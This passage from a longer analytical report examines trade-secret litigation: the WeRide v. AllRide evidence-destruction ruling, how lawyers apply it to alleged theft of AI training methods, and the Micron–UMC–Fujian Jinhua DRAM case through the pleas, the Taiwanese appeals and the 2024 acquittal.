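AllRide produced what it said was the code from October 2018, but Walter concluded that it could not do what the car did in the video. An AllRide engineer had testified that the car measured the speed of the vehicle ahead and decided whether to pass, and the code Walter saw could not make such decisions. AllRide replied that the car had followed waypoints, which are preset coordinates for its route, and that the company had not kept those files. One of its experts said the lane change was possible with the code, the waypoints and a remote control.

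If AllRide was telling the truth, the video was closer to a staged demonstration than to a sign of fast progress, and the ten-week argument is much weaker. If WeRide was right, AllRide had given the court the wrong code. Davila did not decide which was true, but ruled that the discrepancies raised real doubts that nobody could resolve without the emails.

In April 2020 he ordered default judgment against AllRide, Huang and Jing Wang, which meant WeRide would win without a trial. AllRide had proposed that he instead tell the jury it could assume the lost emails were damaging. He rejected this because WeRide would still have had no evidence to build its case with. Courts in the region had split on the standard of proof for such misconduct, and he required only that it be more likely than not.

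WeRide asked for more than $2 million in costs and fees, but the parties settled before Davila decided the amount, according to Crowell & Moring (2020). He dismissed the case on 8 May 2020. DisputeSoft mentions the dismissal and the destroyed evidence but not the settlement, which could give the impression that WeRide lost. In fact, WeRide had all but won because of the destroyed evidence. No court ruled that AllRide had used WeRide's code.

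### Why lawyers cite WeRide in AI cases

Sarah Tishler, a partner at the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, uses WeRide to address what she calls the black box problem. A competitor that steals a customer list starts calling the customers, and one that steals a design may sell a product it could not have made before. But if an engineer takes a frontier laboratory's training code to a competitor, the competitor's next model is a very large set of numbers that contains none of the stolen code. Outsiders can see only that the model has improved, which often happens without theft.

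This is difficult in practice because a company usually has to allege facts that make its claim plausible before a court will let it search the other side's records. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, had revealed training methods for its Grok 4 model in a recruiting presentation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in June 2026. She held that OpenAI had at most received the information passively, which was not enough, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. OpenAI then asked for $1.04 million in legal fees. The court never reached the question of use, but the case shows that suing before finding evidence can be expensive.

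Tishler takes two methods from WeRide. A company can look for abilities that its competitor gained implausibly fast, and for visible details that make sense only if the competitor had the secret. She suggests that in an AI model, such signs might be an unusual design choice or a test score that independent work cannot explain.

China's top court has already applied the first method to a trained model, in a dispute over fingerprint recognition. The plaintiff took 19 months to develop its model, while the defendant had no comparable training data and claimed to have an equivalent model within two months of its founding, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The reasoning works best against new companies, and the defendant was one, as AllRide was.

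It works much less well against an established AI laboratory, which has many researchers, earlier models to build on and frequent releases. Outsiders cannot tell how long its latest improvement should have taken. Tishler concedes that it would be hard to separate an improvement caused by theft from one caused by research. A competitor might also have caught up by distillation, or by starting from a model released by someone else. AllRide made a defence similar to the latter, saying that it built on Autoware, an open-source driving program.

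In CreateAI v. Bot Auto, another dispute over self-driving technology, a Texas court was unwilling to infer much from a competitor's success. According to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, the court refused to presume harm to CreateAI because the company had not shown that Bot Auto held identifiable secrets and was in a position to use them.

If the AllRide video was staged, the company's progress may have been slower than it appeared. An AI laboratory can similarly get a test score far above its model's real ability by training the model on the test questions. A court that treated such a score as a sign of theft would be relying on progress the laboratory had not made.

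The usefulness of the second method, the search for telltale details, depends heavily on what was stolen. Copied model weights would be the easiest case. The owner could compare the two sets of weights if a court gave it access, and even without access it might recognise its model's distinctive patterns in the answers. A stolen chip-cluster design could leave matching code on the competitor's servers. A stolen training insight might leave nothing in the model that another laboratory could not have reached on its own. The roof-mounted radar was a lucky clue because WeRide's software determined where the hardware had to go, and few training methods determine anything that a customer can see.

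Tishler also relies on statements by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that even developers do not fully understand how their models work. These statements matter less than they seem to, because finding out what code and data a developer used to train a model does not require understanding why the model gives a particular answer. The developer may well have kept repositories, training logs and messages that show what it used. Davila wanted this kind of record from AllRide, in the form of weekly reports naming the files each engineer had worked on.

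The harder obstacle is getting the records, and the precedent helps with that only when the defendant is within a court's reach. AllRide had an American affiliate, its lawyers appeared in California, and it could lose its case there for disobeying a court order. A laboratory in Hangzhou with no American business could ignore the same order with little consequence. Tishler told The New York Times in June 2026 that so much distillation happens abroad that it would be "very challenging" to deal with in an American court. Theft by a company with no American presence would raise the same difficulty.

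Proof that a competitor used the files matters mainly for suing the competitor and judging what it gained. Prosecutors don't need it to convict the person who took the files, as Zhang's guilty plea and Ding's surviving theft convictions show.

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, before Judge Davila, may test these ideas next. Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI had a supplier use Apple's secret metal-finishing method. It also alleges that Chang Liu, a former Apple engineer who went to OpenAI, trained an AI agent on Apple's confidential information in March 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Alleges OpenAI Employee Accessed Circuit Plans After Joining Startup* (2026). Apple could show use of its secrets through the supplier's work or the engineer's records, without having to interpret a model. OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of obtaining its hardware secrets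 through returning employees, which Apple denies.

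## How Micron's memory-chip secrets reached UMC and Fujian Jinhua

United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, admitted in a 2020 guilty plea that one of its engineers had used a stolen Micron file to adjust UMC's own design. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company that a judge later acquitted, was paying for that design. In the self-driving cases, no court found that a new employer had used the files an engineer brought along.

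### What it takes to make memory chips

Dynamic random access memory (DRAM), a computer's main working memory, holds each bit of data in its own tiny capacitor. A factory builds billions of these capacitors, and the transistors that control them, in layers on a disc of silicon. Machines lay down a film, print a pattern on it with light, etch part of it away, and implant charged atoms that change how the silicon conducts electricity. The factory repeats steps like these hundreds of times. Each new generation of the process makes smaller features and is named for their approximate size in nanometres (billionths of a metre), so a 20-nanometre process is newer than a 25-nanometre one.

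In 2016 a company with enough money could buy chipmaking machines from Californian firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, but it still had to know how to use them. Design rules set how far apart the parts of a chip must be, and how the layers fit together, so that neighbouring parts don't interfere. The process steps come with settings for each machine, such as how many atoms to implant for each type of transistor. Engineers also need data on yield, the share of chips on a disc that work, and on why the rest failed.

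A newcomer that buys the same etching machine as Micron has to find its own settings by making test chips, measuring the failures and trying again. A change that fixes one layer may spoil another many steps later. Money can buy more test runs, but each run takes weeks, and engineers who have done this before are scarce.

Only four companies in the world could make 20-nanometre DRAM in 2016, and each did it differently, according to training slides from TIPO, Taiwan's intellectual property office. The slides concern a separate theft case, in which the victim had brought in its process from another chip maker and still built an online course to teach it to its own engineers. So documents alone may not be enough, even when their owner is willing to share them. Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer, called this know-how "the art of making something" in *"Amateur" mistakes sink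 thieves of U.S. technology working for China* (Tong, 2020). But the documents are easy to move. Jim Handy, an analyst who also represented Fujian Jinhua in the United States, told Tong that a complete set of DRAM blueprints fits on a tiny memory card.

### Fujian Jinhua's contract with UMC

In 2015 no Chinese company could make advanced DRAM. That year the Chinese chip group Tsinghua Unigroup tried to get the technology by offering $23 billion for Micron. The deal failed because Micron expected American regulators to block it, as Huang recounts in *Micron versus UMC and Fujian Jinhua*, a case study that draws on the Taiwanese judgments.

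Fujian Jinhua took another route. China's government and state bodies set it up in February 2016 with $5.65 billion, solely to design and make DRAM, according to the indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation, et al* (2018). Its stated aim was "to introduce intellects, technology, and resources from Taiwan and the world". Its agreement with UMC dates from about January 2016, a month before its formal founding, and had these terms:

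- UMC would develop a 32-nanometre DRAM process.
- Fujian Jinhua would provide $300 million for equipment and pay UMC another $400 million as the work progressed.
- The two companies would own the technology jointly.
- Fujian Jinhua would mass-produce the chips.

Taiwan's economics ministry approved the agreement in April 2016. Paying another company to develop a process is legal and fairly common, but UMC was a strange choice because it made logic chips, which process data, and had no advanced DRAM technology. Huang suggests that Fujian Jinhua may have wanted a way around Taiwan's restrictions on recruiting for jobs in mainland China, since the agreement let Taiwanese engineers work on its process without leaving Taiwan. A simpler explanation is that UMC had just hired the former head of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary.

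### The three hires and the 900 files

Stephen Chen (Chen Zhengkun) had led Rexchip, a Taiwanese memory maker that Micron bought in 2013. He stayed on as president of the Micron subsidiary and head of the plant that made its 25-nanometre DRAM. He resigned in July 2015 and joined UMC in September as a senior vice president. There he helped negotiate UMC's agreement with Fujian Jinhua, took charge of the division UMC created to carry it out, and recruited several people from his old company. Two of them, J.T. Ho (He Jianting) and Kenny Wang (Wang Yungming), had been managers in process integration, the work of making the manufacturing steps fit together.

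Ho left Micron in October 2015. He kept DRAM files he had copied from its internal server to a personal hard drive, according to *UMC and its high-ranking employees were found guilty* (2020), a Taiwanese law blog's summary of the Taichung District Court's judgment. UMC's IT department then found Micron's material on his work computer. Chen responded by approving two "off network" laptops, on which staff could open Micron's files without the IT department noticing. UMC admitted this, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*.

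Wang was still working at Micron. American prosecutors alleged that from December 2015 he sent Ho confidential information, including specifications for the 25-nanometre chip. Ho introduced him to UMC, which offered to match his salary. Huang reports that UMC also offered a bonus if he signed a second contract with Fujian Jinhua and worked in mainland China. Between 16 and 23 April 2016 Wang copied files to a USB drive and his Google Drive. He told Micron he was leaving for his family's business, signed a declaration that he had kept nothing, and left on 26 April. He started at UMC two days later.

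Prosecutors put the number of files Wang took at more than 900. They charged eight trade secrets, of which Wang allegedly took all eight and Ho took four:

| Trade secret | Form | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything the two men took, as a whole | Micron's way of combining secret and non-secret elements into a DRAM process |
| 2 | 233-page PDF | The 25-nanometre process from beginning to end |
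| 3 and 4 | Two spreadsheets | Implant settings for each type of transistor, and for the software that tracks production |
| 5 | Spreadsheet | Design rules for a 25-nanometre chip |
| 6 | 302-page PDF | The 20-nanometre process |
| 7 | 360-page PDF | The process for the next generation, Micron's most advanced |
| 8 | 260-page PDF | A summary of that newest process, with the reasons for changes from earlier ones |

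The last document may have been among the most useful to a newcomer, because it gave reasons that an engineer normally learns by working on the process. Prosecutors probably included the first secret so that they could still argue that Micron's combination of facts was secret if the defence showed that some of the individual facts were public.

### How UMC used the design rules

In July or August 2016, Rong Letian, a manager at UMC, asked Wang for Micron's data. Wang opened Micron's design rules from his Google Drive on a UMC laptop and gave Rong the figures, which UMC's engineers used for testing and design. American prosecutors said that UMC's own design rules for the 32-nanometre process, in a version dated 1 August, contained Micron's information. Investigators could compare the two documents because Wang had copies of both in his Google Drive.

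The Taichung court convicted Ho, Wang and Rong in 2020 and found that the material had saved UMC considerable time and cost. An appeals court acquitted Rong in 2022, and Taiwan's Supreme Court then sent the case back. The appeals court had still found that Wang gave Rong the design-rule figures, according to TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022).

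Before its plea, UMC argued that 300 of its engineers had spent more than two years developing the process from its own technology, and that it had the research records to prove it (TIPLO, *Taiwan's UMC faces TWD100 million fine in trade secret theft case*, 2020). This could be largely true. In its plea, UMC admitted that Wang had used one file to adjust one set of rules, which is much less than copying Micron's whole process. UMC's engineers probably had to adapt the figures too, because UMC's chip had larger features than Micron's. The admission is evidence of a shortcut within a large project, but nobody has shown publicly how much of the project the shortcut replaced.

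Prosecutors also pointed to five patents and a patent application that UMC and Fujian Jinhua filed between September 2016 and March 2017, all listing Ho as an inventor. They alleged that these filings contained information the same as, or very similar to, Micron's processes. In a civil suit, *United States' Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2018), the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the companies could not have filed so quickly without the stolen secrets. WeRide drew a similar inference from AllRide's ten weeks of progress.

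But patents are public, so if the prosecutors were right, the companies published stolen secrets under their own names in Micron's home country. That would have been reckless for people who knew they were stealing, so whoever approved the filings at Fujian Jinhua may not have known where the ideas came from.

### The buyer and what it knew

The Micron files went into a project with a paying customer, whereas nobody has shown that a buyer was waiting for the files Zhang took from Apple. The customer, Fujian Jinhua, had billions of dollars and was preparing a factory the size of several aircraft hangars, according to SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication. UMC was paid according to its progress, so every month it saved was worth money. Chen knew who at Micron understood the process and hired them. UMC's engineers could then ask Ho or Wang to explain a puzzling figure in a spreadsheet, while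 an engineer who arrives alone with files can explain only the part he worked on.

Some evidence suggested that Fujian Jinhua ordered the theft or knew about it, but did not prove it. The Taichung court found that part of Ho's pay came from Fujian Jinhua, and Ho said he had signed an employment contract with the company in late 2016. A witness said UMC planned to have staff open bank accounts in mainland China to receive bonuses once the work was finished. Chen became Fujian Jinhua's president in February 2017.

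But a company can pay an engineer and hire his boss without knowing what is on his laptop. Ho also took his files in October 2015, four months before Fujian Jinhua existed. Prosecutors in Taiwan never charged the company, and Huang notes that the courts there did not confirm that it helped with the theft. Wang described a personal motive to investigators, saying he cared about the output, "making money, and then retiring."

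### How Micron found out

Micron found its first clue on the laptop Wang returned. He had searched the web for "clear computer data" and run CCleaner to wipe the machine. A second clue came in October 2016, when managers from UMC and Fujian Jinhua used Micron's internal code names at a recruiting event the two companies held in Silicon Valley, Tong reports.

Chen told the audience that UMC had transferred its technology to Fujian Jinhua, but the indictment gives two versions of what he said. In one, UMC had transferred its 25-nanometre chip; in the other, its 32-nanometre design. The agreement covered only UMC's 32-nanometre product, and 25 nanometres was Micron's generation. If Chen did say 25, he either misspoke or came close to an admission.

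Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices in February 2017. Human resources staff warned the engineers, SupplyChainBrain reports. UMC later admitted that Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, notes, USB drives, a laptop and a phone. She put the devices in her locker and left the building with Wang's phone. Wang told investigators that the colleague had borrowed it "because she wanted to see some photos," according to Micron's civil complaint, which Tong quotes. The Taichung court found that Rong had told Ho and Wang to wipe Micron's data from their computers, according to a Bloomberg report that forum user erek reposted in *Engineers found guilty of stealing Micron secrets for China*.

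The investigators still found a lot of evidence, including Micron files on devices belonging to both men. They recovered only one of the two off-network laptops. Someone had reformatted the other's hard drive and kept it from them, so the record of what UMC's staff opened is incomplete.

Taichung prosecutors charged Ho, Wang, Rong and UMC on 31 August 2017, according to Conventus Law (2017). Micron sued UMC and Fujian Jinhua in California that December, Fortune (2018) reported. Fujian Jinhua then sued Micron in China and won an order banning some of Micron's chip sales there, according to Caixin Global's *U.S.-China Microchip Feud Moves Into Federal Court* (2018).

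### The American charges of November 2018

A federal grand jury in California indicted UMC, Fujian Jinhua, Chen, Ho and Wang on 27 September 2018, and the Justice Department made the charges public on 1 November. Rong, whom the Taichung prosecutors had charged, was not among the defendants. The seven counts were:

| Count | Charge | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage | All five |
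| 2 | Conspiracy to commit theft of trade secrets | All five |
| 3 | Economic espionage, by stealing the secrets | Wang |
| 4 | Economic espionage, by copying and passing them on | Wang |
| 5 | Economic espionage, by copying and passing them on | Ho |
| 6 | Theft of trade secrets | Ho |
| 7 | Economic espionage, by receiving and possessing stolen secrets | All five |

Five of the seven counts were for economic espionage. Because Fujian Jinhua was state-owned, prosecutors could present it as a foreign instrumentality much more easily than they could have presented Xpeng, which had private investors. They still had to prove what each defendant knew.

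Prosecutors charged Ho's original taking of the files, in October 2015, as ordinary trade secret theft, and his use of them after February 2016 as economic espionage. The dates suggest that they drew this distinction deliberately. It would have been hard to argue that Ho knew in 2015 that a state-owned company would benefit, because Fujian Jinhua did not yet exist.

The thefts took place in Taiwan and the three individuals were Taiwanese, so prosecutors also needed a connection to the United States. They alleged that Wang had downloaded files from Micron's American servers and stored them on Google's. The recruiting event and the American patents were further links.

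UMC said that the charges were virtually the same as those in Micron's lawsuit and that it regretted prosecutors had not talked to it first, Caixin Global reported. Fujian Jinhua denied stealing anyone's technology.

In the indictment, prosecutors said the secrets were worth "at least $400 million and up to $8.75 billion" to UMC and Fujian Jinhua. They said the value included costs that the two companies had avoided, but they showed no calculation. The lower figure may come from the $400 million that Fujian Jinhua had agreed to pay UMC to develop the process. The higher figure is harder to explain, because it exceeds Fujian Jinhua's entire funding by more than half, so the company could not have spent that much from its own budget.

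Prosecutors also applied the range to the eight secrets "and each of them". Read literally, this means that a spreadsheet of implant settings was worth at least $400 million by itself, though it would be of little use without the rest of the process.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018) put the maximum fine at more than $20 billion for each company, based on the higher estimate of the secrets' value. The legal limit is three times that value, which comes to $1.2 billion at the low end of the range and $26.25 billion at the high end. UMC eventually paid $60 million.

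## Verdicts in the Micron case: the engineers, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

By the end of February 2024, Ho and Wang had received suspended prison sentences in Taiwan, UMC had pleaded guilty in California, and a judge there had found Fujian Jinhua not guilty on every count. Chen, the executive who connected the two companies, had not stood trial in either place. Micron had settled its lawsuits against both companies.

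### The engineers in Taiwan

In June 2020, the Taichung District Court sentenced Rong, the UMC manager who had asked Wang for Micron's design rules, to six and a half years, longer than either Ho or Wang received. Nobody had accused Rong of taking files from Micron, but the court also found that he had told Ho and Wang to wipe Micron's data from their computers, which may explain his longer sentence.

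UMC and its three employees did much better on appeal. On 27 January 2022 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court set the judgment aside and imposed far lighter penalties, according to TIPLO:

| | Taichung District Court, 2020 | Appeal court, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Rong | 6½ years in prison | Not guilty |
| Ho | 5½ years, NT$5 million fine | 1 year, suspended for 4 years; NT$1 million fine; 200 hours of community service |
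| Wang | 4½ years, NT$4 million fine | 6 months, suspended for 2 years; NT$1 million fine; 100 hours of community service |
| UMC | NT$100 million fine (about US$3.5 million) | NT$20 million fine, with 2 years' probation |

The drop was probably due mainly to UMC's settlement with Micron two months earlier. In Taiwan, prosecutors need the owner's complaint to pursue ordinary trade secret theft, but not theft meant for use abroad or in mainland China. Micron withdrew its complaint over the offences that needed one and took no position on leniency for the rest. Ho and Wang had also pleaded guilty, neither had a previous prison sentence, and the prosecutor agreed to suspended sentences. The judges still considered the leak a serious injury to Micron.

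If the offences that needed a complaint were dropped, Ho's and Wang's remaining convictions were probably for taking secrets intending to use them in mainland China. Those convictions would be evidence of the engineers' intent, but they would not show that their customer in China knew about the theft.

The appeal court accepted that Wang had given Rong the design-rule figures but acquitted Rong. The dispute was presumably about whether he knew that the figures were Micron's secrets. Taiwan's Supreme Court sent his case back, and the retrial was still going on in November 2024, more than eight years after he received the figures.

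That month UMC asked the judges to stop Rong and his lawyers from copying an exhibit because it contained UMC's DRAM design rules. Rong was the manager accused of bringing Micron's figures into those rules, and UMC had admitted in California to using Micron's design rules. In *刑事裁定 113年度刑智聲字第33號*, a 2024 order, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court accepted that UMC's rules were its trade secret, citing the company's gate controls and its bans on camera phones and USB storage devices. The court let the defence read the exhibit only on court premises.

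### Why no engineer stood trial in the United States

The United States issued arrest warrants for Chen, Ho and Wang in 2020, but none of them appeared in the San Francisco court. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan or China, as Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case* points out, so the three could avoid trial by staying away.

Ho and Wang were convicted in Taiwan, and their US case remains open. Taichung prosecutors did not charge Chen, so he has been neither convicted nor acquitted. UMC admitted that Chen approved the two off-network laptops its staff used to read Micron's files, but he never had to answer that admission in court.

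Chen's absence hurt the case against Fujian Jinhua more than the case against UMC. He had negotiated the contract for UMC and then become Fujian Jinhua's president, so he was probably the person best placed to say what Fujian Jinhua knew. Ho and Wang had answered questions from Taiwanese investigators, but American courts generally won't accept a suspect's statements to police as evidence against another defendant who had no chance to question that suspect.

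### UMC's guilty plea

On 28 October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets. The count concerned receiving and possessing a trade secret while knowing that someone had stolen it. Prosecutors filed it as a new, much shorter charge in place of the indictment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft*, the deal had these terms:

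- UMC would pay a $60 million fine, the second largest ever in a criminal trade secret case at the time.
- It would spend three years on probation.
- It would help the government prosecute Fujian Jinhua.
- Prosecutors would drop the remaining charges, including economic espionage and conspiracy, along with the government's civil suit against UMC.

UMC's guilty plea did not establish Deputy Attorney General Jeffrey Rosen's statement that the company had stolen Micron's secrets to enable China to become self-sufficient in computer memory. UMC pleaded guilty to a count that did not require proof of a link to a foreign state, and prosecutors dropped the counts that did.

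UMC described the case much more narrowly in its own announcement. It said the case involved one trade secret, about technology that other companies had mass-produced for years. According to UMC, two former Micron employees had broken its rules by bringing confidential material with them, and in August 2016 one of them put figures from it into an early draft of UMC's design rules. UMC said that top management had not known, that the company removed the unauthorised information when management found out, and that no Micron secrets went to Fujian Jinhua.

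Parts of this account are generous to UMC. Chen was a senior vice president in charge of the whole memory project, and he approved the laptops after UMC's IT department had found Micron's files. The claim that top management did not know holds only if he is not counted as top management. Prosecutors did not have to settle the point, because under American law a company is responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, even when they break company policy and senior managers know nothing.

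UMC's claim to have removed Micron's figures from the process is harder to judge. UMC says it transferred the first generation of the technology to Fujian Jinhua in September 2018, which would have left two years to take the figures out. But Chen had said at the recruiting event in Silicon Valley in October 2016 that UMC had already transferred the technology. He may have been referring to an early version, or exaggerating to attract engineers. If UMC did hand over an early version in 2016, Micron's figures could have been in it.

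### How a possible fine of $26 billion became $60 million

The Justice Department's warning of fines above $20 billion came from tripling the highest value that prosecutors put on Micron's secrets. The same formula gives a minimum value for the secret behind the fine that UMC paid:

| | Value of the secrets to the company | Maximum fine (three times the value) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value in the indictment | $8.75 billion | $26.25 billion |
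| Lowest value in the indictment | $400 million | $1.2 billion |
| Smallest value that permits UMC's fine | $20 million | $60 million |

The count in UMC's plea carries a flat limit of $5 million, so the $60 million fine had to be based on an estimate of value, gain or loss. If the two sides used the trade secret formula, which allows a fine of three times the secret's value, they must have accepted that the secret was worth at least $20 million to UMC, a twentieth of the lowest value in the indictment. If they used the general rule, which allows a fine of twice the gain or loss, that gain or loss must have been at least $30 million.

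Some accounts confuse the value of the secrets with the fine. Todd (2020) reports in *The Latham Team That Whittled DOJ's 'China Initiative' Case Against UMC Down*, an interview with UMC's defence lawyers, that the government sought penalties as high as $9 billion. That is roughly the highest alleged value of the secrets, before it is tripled to set the maximum fine.

The indictment covered eight secrets, including the complete manufacturing process for three generations of chip. UMC's plea covered one, which the company admitted using to adjust a set of design rules. Taking a shortcut on one document must have saved UMC far less than the cost of developing a whole process.

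Proving a higher value would also have been difficult. The Supreme Court held in *Southern Union* (2012) that a jury must find beyond a reasonable doubt any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. To get anywhere near $20 billion, prosecutors would have had to defend, against UMC's expert witnesses, a figure larger than Fujian Jinhua's entire funding.

The Taichung judgment, four months before the plea, gave UMC another argument. Taiwanese prosecutors had asked the court to make UMC hand over $700 million in gains, probably the $300 million for equipment plus the $400 million in fees that Fujian Jinhua had promised. The judges refused and, according to UMC, found no evidence that it had used the leaked secret or passed it to Fujian Jinhua. Catherine Palmer, one of UMC's lawyers, told Todd that parts of the ruling helped in the talks with American prosecutors.

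UMC's summary of that judgment is hard to reconcile with other accounts, in which the court found that Micron's material had saved UMC considerable time and cost, or with the plea, in which UMC admitted that Wang used a file to adjust its design rules. The judges may have distinguished between using the figures in a draft and using them in the finished process, a distinction that UMC's phrase "early draft" also suggests.

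Palmer's colleague Leslie Caldwell, a former head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said the defence had shown prosecutors that many allegations lacked support. As a defence lawyer describing her own side's success, she was not neutral, but the outcome is consistent with her account. Prosecutors also wanted UMC's help against Fujian Jinhua, and they agreed to the smaller charge partly to get it.

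A trial would have been a serious risk for UMC, which earned more than a third of its revenue in the United States. Caldwell called the charges "enterprise-threatening". According to *UMC and its high-ranking employees were found guilty*, the fine was 15 percent of the contract's $400 million in development fees, which Fujian Jinhua allegedly paid in full.

### The trial of Fujian Jinhua

UMC's plea left Fujian Jinhua as the only defendant whom American prosecutors could bring to trial. David Anderson, the US Attorney in San Francisco, expected that trial in 2021, but Fujian Jinhua's lawyers opened their defence in April 2022, and closing arguments came in September 2023.

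Judge Maxine Chesney heard the case without a jury, which in federal court requires the consent of the defendant, the prosecutors and the judge.

#### What prosecutors had to prove

Fujian Jinhua faced two conspiracy counts and one count of economic espionage for receiving and possessing stolen secrets. To convict it on the espionage count, Chesney had to be sure that the company had obtained a Micron trade secret, that it knew the secret was stolen, and that prosecutors had proved the state link.

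The link to the Chinese state was the easy part of the case against Fujian Jinhua. The company was state-owned, so if it knowingly bought stolen secrets for its own factory, it could hardly deny knowing that a foreign instrumentality would benefit. By contrast, ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reports that a judge reversed Ding's convictions for economic espionage because the evidence did not show that he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would.

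Showing that Fujian Jinhua knew about the theft was much harder. A court normally attributes an employee's actions and knowledge to a company only if the employee was working for that company at the time. Fujian Jinhua did not exist when Ho took his files, and Chen and Wang were both working for UMC when Chen approved the laptops and Wang opened the design rules.

For the conspiracy counts, prosecutors had to show that someone acting for Fujian Jinhua had agreed to the theft, but not that any secret reached the company.

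#### The evidence about the company's knowledge

Prosecutors centered their case on Chen, claiming that he had orchestrated the transfer of Micron's design and conspired with two other former Micron engineers. In closing arguments, they said that "three executives" of Fujian Jinhua had conspired and stolen the secrets, according to Law360's *USA v. United Microelectronics Corporation et al*. The three were probably Chen, Ho and Wang.

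Calling Chen, Ho and Wang executives of Fujian Jinhua assumed much of what prosecutors had to prove. The label was accurate for Chen from February 2017, when he became the company's president. Before then, the case for linking Ho to the company was stronger than the case for linking Wang, because Fujian Jinhua paid part of Ho's salary.

The rest of the case in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) was mainly circumstantial. It included the contract with UMC, the joint patent filings and the recruiting event in California, which Chinese officials attended. The day after the event, Chen and the mayors of two Chinese cities visited American equipment makers.

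Chen is the only person at Fujian Jinhua whom the indictment identifies as knowing about the stolen files. Some of its strongest evidence of intent is that Wang, before leaving Micron, searched the web for news about China's support for memory chips and UMC's work with Fujian Jinhua. The searches help show that Wang knew who would benefit, but they aren't evidence that Fujian Jinhua knew about Wang.

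Prosecutors could argue that Chen brought his knowledge with him when he became Jinhua's president. They would then have had to show, without Chen, that the technology he received there still contained Micron's secrets and that he knew it. Proving that he knew about the files in 2015 and 2016 might not have been enough if UMC had removed them by 2018.

#### The defence and UMC's help

Fujian Jinhua's main defense was that UMC had deceived it. Its lawyers said it had relied on UMC's promise that the technology would be "clean" (Eslinger, 2022, *Trade Secret Thief Pledged 'Clean' IP, Chipmaker Says At Trial*). UMC's guilty plea made this argument easier, since it showed that UMC staff had hidden the files even from their own IT department and so might well have hidden them from a customer too.

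Fujian Jinhua's chair testified by video from China in August 2023 that the company "would never" use stolen trade secrets. Eslinger (2023) reported in *Exec Unsure How Auditor Found Its Chips Free Of Stolen IP* that, on cross-examination, the chair couldn't explain how an outside auditor had confirmed that the company's memory technology contained no stolen material. An auditor without Micron's confidential documents would have little to compare the technology with. But a poor audit does not show that the person who relied on it knew of a theft, and Fujian Jinhua did not have to prove its innocence.

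UMC had promised prosecutors "substantial assistance", the South China Morning Post reported. Its public admissions covered the hiring, the laptops, Wang's use of the design rules and the hiding of evidence during the Taiwanese raid, all of which concerned what UMC's own people had done at UMC. The question that mattered most for Fujian Jinhua was whether UMC had transferred Micron's secrets, and UMC had announced on the day of its plea that it never did. If its witnesses repeated that at trial, their testimony helped the defence, although UMC was the government's main cooperating company.

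#### The verdict

Chesney found Fujian Jinhua not guilty on 27 February 2024. She ruled orally, and the one-page order that followed did not discuss her reasons, according to Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). In a federal criminal trial without a jury, the judge has to state specific findings only if one side asks for them before the verdict. Prosecutors cannot appeal the acquittal.

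The usual account of her reasoning comes from a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. According to the report, prosecutors failed to prove that Fujian Jinhua had misappropriated Micron's data. That could mean that no stolen data reached the company, or that some did but nobody there knew it was stolen.

Chesney could have convicted Fujian Jinhua of conspiring to obtain the data even without proof that the company received it. She acquitted it of both conspiracy counts, so she probably also doubted that anyone acting for the company had agreed to a theft.

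### How UMC could be guilty and Fujian Jinhua not

Suppose a car maker pays a supplier to design a gearbox, and one of the supplier's engineers copies dimensions from a rival's stolen drawings. The supplier is guilty because of what its engineer did. The car maker has received the stolen dimensions too, but it is guilty only if someone acting for it knew they were stolen.

UMC was in the supplier's position, and it employed both Wang and the senior vice president who arranged a way to read the files without detection. Prosecutors did not need to prove that UMC's board had approved the theft or that the secret had left the company. To convict Fujian Jinhua, they needed proof that the knowledge had passed to it from UMC.

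UMC pleaded guilty in exchange for a lesser charge, and American courts do not treat one defendant's guilty plea as proof against another. Fujian Jinhua went to trial. It had less to lose than UMC because it had no large American business and the Commerce Department had cut it off from American suppliers in 2018.

### Whether the case was weak or the buyer out of reach

One explanation of the acquittal is that prosecutors charged the right company but could not reach the evidence. Fujian Jinhua funded the project, was to own half of the technology and build the chips, and made Chen its president in the same month that Taiwanese investigators raided UMC. Its files and staff were in China, and the three people who knew most about the theft did not come to the trial. A buyer that had ordered the theft would have had good reason to use a contractor in another country and to get a promise that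 the technology would not be stolen.

The other explanation is that the government charged Fujian Jinhua on suspicion. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cited analysts who said that many American accusations against Chinese companies were fabricated and based on inference. The paper has an obvious interest in defending Chinese companies, and the theft at UMC was real. But the public evidence that Fujian Jinhua knew about it does rest on inference.

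Taiwan's handling of the case also suggests that the American case was weak. Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices, seized the engineers' devices and questioned Ho and Wang in person, but prosecutors there never charged Fujian Jinhua. By 2020, American prosecutors had agreed to drop most of their allegations against UMC, including the ones about patents.

The evidence fits a weak case better than a strong one that failed because of distance, at least on whether Fujian Jinhua knew of the theft in 2016. But the two explanations overlap, since a case can be weak because the best evidence is out of reach. Taiwanese investigators also lacked Fujian Jinhua's internal records, and they never recovered one of the two off-network laptops. Messages between Chen and the company from 2016 to 2018 would do much to settle the question.

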